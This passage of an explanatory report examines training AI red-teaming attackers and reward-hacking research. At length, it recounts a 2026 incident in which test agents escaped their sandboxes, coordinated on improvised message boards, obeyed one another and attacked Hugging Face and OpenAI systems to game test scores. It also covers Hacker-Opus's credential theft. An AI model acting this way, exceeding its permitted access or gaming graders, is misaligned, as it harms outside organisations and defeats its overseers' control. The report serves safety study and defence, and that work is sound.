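| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing ordinary chats into the training data made the models look safe on plain questions, but most of the misalignment remained. Even a mixture with only 5% insecure code caused some misalignment when the cue was present. For GPT-4o, ordinary training afterwards worked much better than mixing, though a little misalignment remained.

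### Were the cheats planted?

One objection is that the Anthropic model didn't discover the cheats itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which presents a simpler test of reward hacking, argues that experiments relying on prompts or hand-picked examples of cheating may not reflect how misalignment arises in real training. Training on documents about cheating might also cause some of the misalignment directly. In Jose and Stastny's work, it made the model more willing to use blackmail even before the model had learned to cheat.

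MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the cheats because, according to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover them unaided. The wider misbehaviour also appeared when the team used hints in the prompt instead of documents, so the documents can't be the whole cause. But with hints, the team was still telling the model what cheating is, so it is unclear whether a model that finds its own loopholes would change in the same way.

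Yudelson and Ivanov tested this on two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b. They gave the models a varied set of exploitable programming tasks without describing any cheats. Both models found cheats during training and then cheated more often on several tasks they hadn't seen. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. On one set of tasks where the researchers thought they had ruled out simple tricks, GPT-OSS replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success.

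The models did not become broadly misaligned. Their scores on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study were near zero both before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring scenario at both points. Forbidding the models to cheat, in very strong terms, briefly reduced the cheating and did not make them more misaligned. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding that warnings made the problem worse. The models never mentioned the prohibition in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it.

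This is the strongest published evidence against treating the Anthropic result as a general rule. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on examples of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of programming tricks instead of a general character, but they say longer or better-tuned training might have had a different effect.

A reproduction at the UK's AI Security Institute did teach models the cheats, and it produced consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, even the most affected models had misalignment rates of only about 4% to 12%. One commenter on their post says other attempts failed and were never published. If so, the published studies make the effect look more reliable than it is.

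The other objection is that MacDiarmid and colleagues chose environments that the model could exploit. Qi, Wright and colleagues, including MacDiarmid and two other researchers from the original study, addressed this in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments known to be exploitable, and consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run whose developer made little effort to prevent cheating. Such experiments can show what frequent cheating does to a model, but not how often ordinary training leads to it.

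### Pursuing the reward instead of a harmful goal

Hacker-Opus, the model in the later study, behaved differently from the 2025 model. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole login credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It did so even after describing a target as real. Some of the simulations copied recent incidents, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

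Hacker-Opus would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. But when a test had no clear grader and misbehaviour would earn nothing, the model seemed well behaved. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. They conclude that it would do almost anything for a high score on the current task, but did not pursue a harmful goal beyond that task.

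The made-up calculation about a trustworthy and an untrustworthy character doesn't fit Hacker-Opus very well. The model seems to have learned to pursue a high score, and its harmful actions were ways of raising it. Rogero describes related evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation. They trained OpenAI's o3 on a set of assumptions about what users, developers and the grader prefer, then tested whether it would follow human instructions or the grader's preferences when the two conflicted. As training went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader's.

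Developers may find this form of spread harder to detect. One of the researchers says it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that Hacker-Opus is misaligned. To reveal the misalignment, a test would need a visible score, a way to raise that score by doing harm, and enough freedom for the model to act.

### Does training a model to attack have the same effect?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether rewarding a model for authorised attacks causes wider misbehaviour. The existing evidence comes from models that wrote insecure code or cheated on tests, and it gives reasons both to expect this effect and to doubt it.

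Training a model to attack may not make it broadly misaligned, mainly because permission seems to matter. An attacker model does what its developer asks, so rewarding successful attacks does not necessarily make it less trustworthy in general. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if users had asked for that code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither did models trained to accept harmful requests. Writing attacks for red-teaming resembles both cases.

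But permission may not fully remove the problem. Dubiński and colleagues retested models that had been trained to write insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. An attacker model might behave well in ordinary use but badly when a prompt resembles a red-teaming exercise. OpenAI mixed ordinary tasks into GPT-Red's training to preserve its other abilities, but the mixing experiments suggest that this could hide such a problem instead of preventing it.

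Permission to attack a defender also doesn't cover cheating the grader. OpenAI's attackers cheated in this way by exploiting ambiguous grading, and training rewarded them for it. If such rewards teach a model to pursue the score by any available means, as seems to have happened with Hacker-Opus, telling it in the prompt that the exercise is authorised may help little. Checking that attacks obey the rules and fixing faulty graders would then do more to reduce the risk.

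OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, so any wider misbehaviour in it would mainly affect OpenAI's own systems. When the same model is both attacker and assistant, as in Self-RedTeam, misbehaviour it learns as the attacker could reach users.

To test this directly, researchers would train copies of one model to write the same kinds of attacks, with equal amounts of training. The prompts would tell one copy that the target's owner had approved the attack, tell another nothing about approval, and forbid a third from attacking. Half the runs would use a reliable judge and half a judge with known loopholes. The researchers would then give the original model and every copy ordinary programming work with an exploitable test, along with misalignment questions, only some of which resembled the attack prompts. If the copies with permission and a reliable judge behaved like the original, training on authorised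 attacks would probably be safe in this respect. If only the copies with a faulty judge got worse, the cause would be reward hacking during training rather than practice at attacking.

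## The 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents on OpenAI and Hugging Face systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were general-purpose models doing training tasks or taking tests of hacking ability, and they attacked the computers around them to get better scores. This was not self-play, because no attacker was training against a defender, but the agents exploited their environment as the hiders did when they left the hide-and-seek arena.

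OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, doesn't mention GPT-Red, and no published evidence seems to connect GPT-Red with the attack. Outsiders can't fully rule out a connection, because OpenAI has withheld some details of how it trained the main model involved. The case is relevant here because OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its agents for exploiting the systems they ran on.

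### Blocked tasks and a shared server

OpenAI runs agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the agents can reach. Many of these had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server that fetched it from the internet. Many sandboxes used the same server, so it linked agents that were supposed to work alone.

The trouble began with training tasks that agents couldn't complete as written. On 8 May, an agent without internet access had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It tried to make the package server fetch them and failed, but the attempt left a file on the server. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

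By 26 May, agents had made the server send requests to the internet for them, partly using information from the board. At about that time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the board remained in use.

On 26 June, agents took over the server through a flaw in how it renewed access tokens. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string called a flag. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July, and OpenAI discovered the takeover on 5 July.

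OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the known flaw and installed a fresh copy, which erased the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the response did not yet know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The new server was still shared and connected to the internet. On 8 July, agents used it to get online again and set up another message board. The next day they took control of a test application that another organisation was running on the cloud service Modal, and later used it as a base for further attacks. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

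On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential files, including credentials. Later that day, agents exploited a second flaw to run their own commands on the servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

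Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July they regained control of the package server, and on 19 July they took over a cluster of research computers and also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. In a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left on the package server. They used these to make themselves administrators without having to rediscover the attack.

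An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running. It disclosed its role on 21 July and says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

### What the agents were after

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the main outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board, and that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Spanish news report *Los agentes de IA de OpenAI hicieron trampas para aprobar sus pruebas* (OKDIARIO) says OpenAI accepted the figure of 700.

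Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer without doing the task. But they had read the public paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer. Many hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked.

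To study motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or records. The team did not check these labels in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate.

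The agents had misjudged the test, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the one it had already worked out.

OpenAI's technical report gives a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Its shorter summary mentions both motives but still treats the search for solutions as a main cause. If agents only want answers, a developer can protect the answer keys, but agents trying to understand a scorer may attack any system they think is connected to it. Some of these agents hoped that Hugging Face's computers helped run the test.

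After the attack began, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The team found no agent that tried to alert a human.

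Agents also took orders from each other. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. Instructions on a message board resemble an indirect prompt injection because they come from a source with no authority over the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, had been trained to resist GPT-Red's injections, but that training apparently did not make it reliably distrust other agents. However, these agents shared a goal, whereas an ordinary injection tries to turn an agent against its user.

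The investigation had important limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, without payment from the company, and studied about 1,300 records of agents' work. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They warn that Sol made mistakes and may have described the agents too favourably. They couldn't run the main model themselves. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour, so the evidence on training comes from OpenAI alone.

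### What OpenAI found in its training runs

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to keep working on hard problems and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The model was in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed.

OpenAI gives two examples of training that rewarded exploits. In one, an agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the hidden program, copied it and earned a reward. In the other, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gained administrator rights on the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded.

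Reinforcement learning may be especially likely to encourage cheating on impossible tasks. For example, GRPO, the method used for RL-Hammer, provides no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. But if one attempt gets the reward by cheating, training makes cheating more likely and honest attempts less likely. OpenAI's report doesn't say whether its algorithm works this way.

OpenAI searched past training and test runs for related behaviour, using AI monitors that read the agents' written reasoning. The table separates what OpenAI observed from what it inferred.

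| Behaviour | What OpenAI observed | What OpenAI inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Probing systems outside the task | It became more common during part of one training run that contributed to the main model. | Rewarding it may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. |
| Unauthorised messages between agents | The overall rate stayed roughly level in one such run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. | It probably grew out of training with an approved collaboration tool, and made the idea of a message board more obvious. |
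| Persistence | Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. | Persistence on impossible tasks pushed agents towards forbidden methods. |

The increase in probing is evidence that the behaviour developed during training, but doesn't show that the rewards caused it. The model was probably also becoming more capable and more persistent, and either could have led to more probing. OpenAI had also adjusted its monitors after the incident to find this kind of behaviour, and it reports the increase for only one run.

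A stronger test would be to repeat part of the training without rewarding exploits and compare the resulting models. That would be hard now, because OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that even its own researchers could no longer query the model.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the agents had learned a tendency to build message boards. They rebuilt their board about a day after the evaluations resumed, using a different method. Yet the agent that started the main July board seemed to come up with the idea on its own after hours of probing the server, and its reasoning showed no sign that it knew of an earlier board. This doesn't rule out a learned tendency, because reinforcement learning can make a line of thought more likely without leaving any memory of earlier attempts.

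### Habit, persistence or a weak sandbox

If the agents were acting on a learned habit, a copy of the model never rewarded for exploits should look for loopholes less often. The habit might also appear in tasks the agents could have solved honestly. The July evidence suggests that being stuck mattered more. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If training did create a habit, the agents seem to have acted on it mainly when honest methods failed.

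Another possibility is that a capable, persistent model will try forbidden methods whenever a task is hard enough, even if training never rewarded them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* presents a version of this view, arguing that AI models have cheated on tests for years and can now also hack very well. If so, other capable models should behave similarly given the same tasks and enough time. Board use did increase with reasoning time, and GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack. But OpenAI found improvised communication between agents in the training of several models, so Sol may have learned similar habits. The research model's 95% share is also inconclusive unless we know how many agents of each model OpenAI had started.

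OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, so the existence of a message board is weak evidence that most agents would start one. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting one up, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so is about 86%. The speed with which agents joined the attack is better evidence of their general tendencies, although it describes only agents that had already found the board.

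Some experts blame the sandbox, and better isolation would very likely have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, left agents with a shared route to the internet and missed several warnings. The weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but OpenAI still has to explain why they tried to.

In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger thezvi argues that better safeguards won't be enough without changes to training, and that nobody knows how to make those changes. In his follow-up post, *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, he also blames poor supervision, since the agents ran for days without a person watching them.

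In preliminary tests after the incident, running the models with the software and instructions from OpenAI's products cut their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The behaviour therefore depends strongly on the setting, but any learned habit may remain. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on bad behaviour can act well until a prompt resembles their training.

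These explanations can all be partly true, and they overlap because OpenAI deliberately trained the main model to be persistent. The containment failures are well documented, and there is strong evidence that agents turned to forbidden methods when stuck. The evidence that rewarded exploits made the attack more likely is weaker, but the recorded rewards make this plausible.

Researchers could take saved versions of a model from different points in its training and run them in a simulated copy of the July network, giving each version the same solvable and impossible tasks and the same amount of reasoning. If later versions probed more even on tasks they could solve, a learned habit would be the better explanation. If the versions differed only in how often their attacks succeeded, greater ability would be enough to explain the difference.

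### OpenAI's response and later findings

OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its research systems and plans several changes to training. The models' early training data will include more examples about unauthorised access and harm to outsiders. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI will use more reward models (models that score behaviour) to discourage exploits. It will also train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels, which would include improvised message boards. When misalignment passes a set threshold, staff will have to intervene in the training run.

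OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations. It says the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. If the system had been running in May, it might also have kept the exploits from earning further rewards. OpenAI's August publications include no test of whether the changes to training reduce the behaviour.

How developers score failed cheating also matters. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article from October, describes work by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They found that an agent caught cheating in the July test received the same failing score as one that admitted it couldn't solve the task. Suppose a success earns 1, an honest failure earns 0, a cheat goes unnoticed with probability c, and being caught costs k. Cheating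 on an impossible task then pays whenever

$$c-(1-c)k>0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

If there is no penalty, any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile, whereas a penalty of 1 makes it worthwhile only if more than half of the cheats go unnoticed. Knox thinks the lack of a penalty was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. Since OpenAI says its version of the test didn't check for cheating, his argument applies best to the scoring that the agents expected. A test score doesn't change a model unless it is used in training, so penalties for cheating would have their main effect there, and only if the grader catches enough of the cheating.

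In its August report, OpenAI described the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. Its later findings suggest that the underlying behaviour was more common. Its web page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now says OpenAI first saw the attack mainly as a security issue, but has since realised that models were using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. As of September, the attack was still the most severe case OpenAI had found.

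OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity during training and evaluations. Some agents used exposed passwords or reached pages meant for registered users, and others left each other messages on public wikis. A notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent accessed private data. According to Financiarul, OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety problems, and by mid-October it had suspended training of its most advanced systems. These decisions suggest that the company did not think its earlier changes had solved the problem.

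### Incidents at other companies

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says the Anthropic cases happened during misconfigured evaluations. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't show whether training had made them more willing to attack. Anthropic's later experiment with Hacker-Opus shows that rewarding cheating can lead a Claude model to attack outside companies, but it doesn't show that this happened in the earlier cases. Anthropic and Meta could test whether training played a part by searching their models' training records for rewarded exploits, as OpenAI did.

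## How trained attackers could be used against their developers

OpenAI's agents attacked its systems without outside help. An outsider could also turn a developer's red-teaming work against it by stealing a trained attacker, building a similar one, or reusing the attacks the original found.

### Stealing the attacker

Someone who copied GPT-Red's weights, the parameters it learned in training, could run it without OpenAI's knowledge or restrictions. They wouldn't need much skill at red-teaming, because OpenAI built GPT-Red to work on unfamiliar targets. Wallace and colleagues report that a few examples or some general guidance are enough to steer it towards a particular kind of attack. A thief could also resume its training against a newer model, as the Go researchers did with their attacker after KataGo was repaired.

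OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys. According to OpenAI's announcement, this keeps the malicious abilities it trained into GPT-Red away from adversaries, while its products still become more robust. The separation prevents a customer from coaxing GPT-Red's skills out of ChatGPT, but it doesn't stop a hacker or a dishonest employee from copying GPT-Red's weights. Preventing that depends on ordinary computer security.

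The entry *OpenAI Develops Powerful Offensive AI 'GPT-Red' for Security Testing* in the OECD's AI incident monitor classifies GPT-Red as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor uses "incident" only for cases where harm has occurred. An AI system wrote the explanation for the classification, and the OECD notes that entries don't represent its official views, so the label is not independent evidence of how dangerous GPT-Red is.

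ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes OpenAI's list of security measures, including access controls, monitoring, a programme against insider threats, and egress controls (limits on data leaving the network). Egress controls work well for protecting model weights because the files are so large. If a model took up one terabyte and no more than a gigabyte a day could leave the network, copying it out would take almost three years.

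This kind of security is usually measured on a five-level scale from a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading AI companies at roughly level 3, which it says should stop criminal groups and insiders but not states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report from December 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below. Reuters could not verify this.

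The companies' own statements don't contradict these ratings. Anthropic admitted in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against state hackers and sophisticated insiders, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the same story, adds that Anthropic accepts that it needs to invest more. OpenAI replied that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them.

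No theft of GPT-Red or any other trained attacker seems to be publicly documented. The closest cases involve other things of value:

- In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the hacker apparently got no training data or algorithms.
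- In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as access to the model and doesn't mention stolen weights.

The second case is more relevant to GPT-Red. Someone with a few days' access to an attacker model could have it write attacks against a chosen target and take the results without copying its weights. A developer therefore has to guard the use of an attacker as closely as its weights. The developer's other models could also pose this threat, since OpenAI's agents took over a cluster of the company's research computers in July.

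Thieves might pass over GPT-Red because a company's newest general-purpose model is useful for far more. GPT-Red would also work poorly against current OpenAI models unless the thief trained it further, since GPT-5.6 resists most of its attacks. OpenAI has published no tests of GPT-Red against other companies' models, so its effectiveness against those is unknown. A stolen copy would probably do the most damage to products that still run on older OpenAI models.

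A developer can reduce the risk by giving few people access to the attacker and deleting versions it no longer needs. OpenAI trained several weaker predecessors of GPT-Red over about six months, and each one needs protection until it is deleted. But Newsit points out that stricter access controls and limits on handling research data could slow the development of new models, which companies in close competition will be reluctant to accept.

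### Building a similar attacker

An outsider who can't steal GPT-Red could try to train something like it. Several research teams have published methods for training attackers, and Wallace and colleagues describe the steps of their self-play method. An outsider would still lack GPT-Red's starting model, its collection of defenders and OpenAI's computing power. One of GPT-Red's creators says that training such an attacker is not trivial for outsiders, according to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026).

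In a scaling study, Panfilov and colleagues examined how much a weaker starting model matters. They had 22 open models write jailbreaks against 29 targets, which gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Most of the attackers would have refused, so the team first removed their refusals with brief training on about 1,500 harmful examples. For each harmful request, an attacker could make up to 25 attempts and revise them after seeing the target's answers. The request counted as a success if any attempt worked.

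The team measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap is positive when the attacker is the more capable model. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. For most targets, the attack success rate followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

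$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(k\delta+b)}}$$

The constant k sets how steep the curve is, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The study's median values are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. The table applies them to a made-up target that scores 80%.

| Attacker's score | Gap δ | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |

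The target is the same in every row. An unchanged deployed model can therefore become easier to attack because better open models have been released.

The curve for Qwen2.5 models closely predicted results for closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, which were outside the original fit. But those targets were all more capable than every attacker in the study, so the experiment tested only the lower part of the curve. Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their ability suggested. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training and, in some of the models, a tendency to refuse harmless requests.

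An outsider also doesn't need an expensive model as judge. Using a different judge to guide the attacker barely changed the chance that at least one of the 25 attempts would succeed. A better judge only made it easier to pick the best attempt in advance.

The study is a limited guide to rebuilding GPT-Red because it covers jailbreaks, whereas GPT-Red specialises in prompt injections, and because nobody had trained its attackers to attack. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training might turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker than the curve predicts, but note that attackers trained on one target often transfer poorly to newer ones. RL-Hammer later showed both effects. Its small attacker usually beat GPT-5 after training against it, while versions trained only on other models almost always failed. The curve is best read as an estimate of what an outsider can do without training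 an attacker.

Open models are now close enough to closed ones to make this a practical concern. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). It came out about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi 2.5 was competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

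Moonshot says its newer model, Kimi K3, trails the best closed models overall but beats GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Neither comparison tested how well the models write prompt injections. More capable models were better attackers in the scaling study, which gives some reason to expect general ability to carry over to this task.

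If open models reach the level of GPT-5.5, outsiders will have as good a starting point as OpenAI had. They may not need to repeat GPT-Red's extra training, because it mattered most on hard targets and an outsider can choose an easy one.

An outsider would also need a model to practise on. Companies can ban accounts that send thousands of hostile queries, but the outsider could use an imitation of the company's model instead. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models, a supply that is hard to cut off because the accounts are legitimate. Distillation experiments by Angell and colleagues suggest that an imitation trained on such logs might be a useful practice target, though nobody seems to have shown this for a closed model.

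Companies can make rebuilding more expensive by limiting suspicious queries and by hiding their models' reasoning and token probabilities, which GPT-Red often had access to in training. Panfilov and colleagues also recommend testing how well a new model attacks other models before releasing it, and retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. Retesting could cost little compared with training an attacker, since a developer can start by running the new open model in its existing test software.

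### Leaked and published attacks

Attacks that already work are the easiest to reuse, because anyone can copy the text without access to the model that wrote it. Wallace and colleagues published eight randomly chosen GPT-Red attacks that worked on an older OpenAI model but not on GPT-5.6, along with both models' responses. Other developers can learn from these examples, but anyone can also try them on a product that still runs on the older model. When the team replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against earlier GPT-5 models that it had not targeted, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often. GPT-Red's attacks don't always transfer so well, which limits the value of a leaked list.

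OpenAI holds far more attacks than it has published. A leak of its test data could be worse than a leak of its training data, because the test data includes the stronger attacks that OpenAI kept out of GPT-5.6's training. Some of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest model at the time, though grading errors probably account for some of the successes.

A leak could also help an outsider train an attacker. RL-Hammer and PISmith needed special techniques because attacks rarely succeeded early in training. Someone with thousands of successful attacks could first train a model to imitate them, then use reinforcement learning from a much better starting point. No such leak seems to be documented.

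Whether researchers should publish the attacks they discover depends largely on how soon someone else would find them. In ordinary software security, researchers often report a flaw privately and publish after an agreed delay, so that the company has time to fix it. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1% chance that a criminal finds the same attack independently. Over a delay of 90 days, the chance that this happens is

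$$1 - 0.99^{90} \approx 60\%$$

In that case, secrecy would often protect nobody and would keep other developers from preparing. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the total chance is about 9%, and waiting makes much more sense.

The fake chain of thought is some evidence for the higher range, because three outside researchers found it independently of GPT-Red. But one case can't establish a rate, and rediscovered attacks are easier to notice than those nobody rediscovers. GPT-Red's more intricate attacks may also be harder for people to find, which would favour a longer delay for those attacks.

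Researchers can also publish how a kind of attack works but give the text of working attacks only to affected companies, releasing it publicly later or not at all. This helps developers who can generate their own examples and train on them, but it helps a small company less, because the company may need the actual text to test whether its product is vulnerable.

While new safeguards were still in testing, OpenAI published how GPT-Red had fooled Vendy, the vending agent in its office. That was reasonable for a vending machine, but a similar description of a bank's agent would have given criminals a useful hint before the fix was ready.

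Delay works only if a fix is coming, and many systems get one late or never. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on its hardest direct-injection test as the company's best model from four months earlier. A business that stays on the earlier model, perhaps to avoid retesting its product, keeps the higher failure rate. With open-weight models, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall copies already downloaded.

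Delaying publication only postpones the exposure of systems that will never get a fix. Their operators need a warning detailed enough to let them remove an agent's access to sensitive data or require a person to approve its actions. Developers could send such warnings before publishing, but they can't notify people who downloaded a model anonymously.

CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 opposing a ban on open-weight models, arguing in part that defenders need abilities comparable to those of attackers. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because advanced closed models had mistaken its attempts to reverse-engineer the attack for an exploit and blocked them.

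This argument supports access to capable models more than it supports publishing attacks. A developer could keep its attacker private and still help other companies by running it against their products and sending them the results privately. OpenAI did something similar with Vendy, which another company, Andon Labs, had built.

### Attack skill in products and in the developer's own agents

If a developer trains the same parameters to attack and to defend, as in the Self-RedTeam method of Liu and colleagues, the released model can retain the attacking skill, and anyone who downloads it can prompt it to attack. No one has yet measured how much skill the training adds. A developer can avoid the problem by training the attacker as a separate model, or as an adapter that is deleted before release.

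In the July incident, a developer's own agents attacked the developer without any outsider's involvement. OpenAI traces the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. The evidence that training caused this behaviour is incomplete, but better isolation would probably have contained it, and not rewarding exploits during training may make it less likely.

### The developer's advantages and their limits

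A developer starts well ahead of outside attackers. In its post on the Atlas browser, OpenAI lists full access to its models' internals, knowledge of its own defences and large amounts of computing power as ways to stay ahead. A developer can also attack a model before release, when no outsider can reach it, and change the model in response. It can use the weaknesses it finds to train the next model to resist similar attacks, while outsiders can only exploit them. GPT-5.6's results suggest that these advantages are real, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI.

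Panfilov and colleagues used their scaling curve to predict that human red-teamers, whom they modelled as attackers scoring 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, will succeed less often as models overtake them. If so, success will depend more on who has the best attacker model, which favours a leading developer because it has its newest model before anyone else does. The forecast assumes that four automated methods adequately represent human ingenuity, which is doubtful given how well people did in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues.

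Even a large lead may not be enough, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the developer missed. Suppose a system has N weaknesses. The developer finds and fixes each with probability d, and an outsider independently finds each with probability a. The outsider's chance of finding at least one that is still open is

$$P = 1-\bigl(1-a(1-d)\bigr)^{N}$$

Suppose an AI system has 200 weaknesses, and the developer has a 90% chance of finding each one while an outsider has only a 5% chance. If these chances are independent, the outsider has about a 63% chance of finding at least one weakness the developer missed. The developer would need a 99% chance of finding each weakness to reduce that to about 10%.

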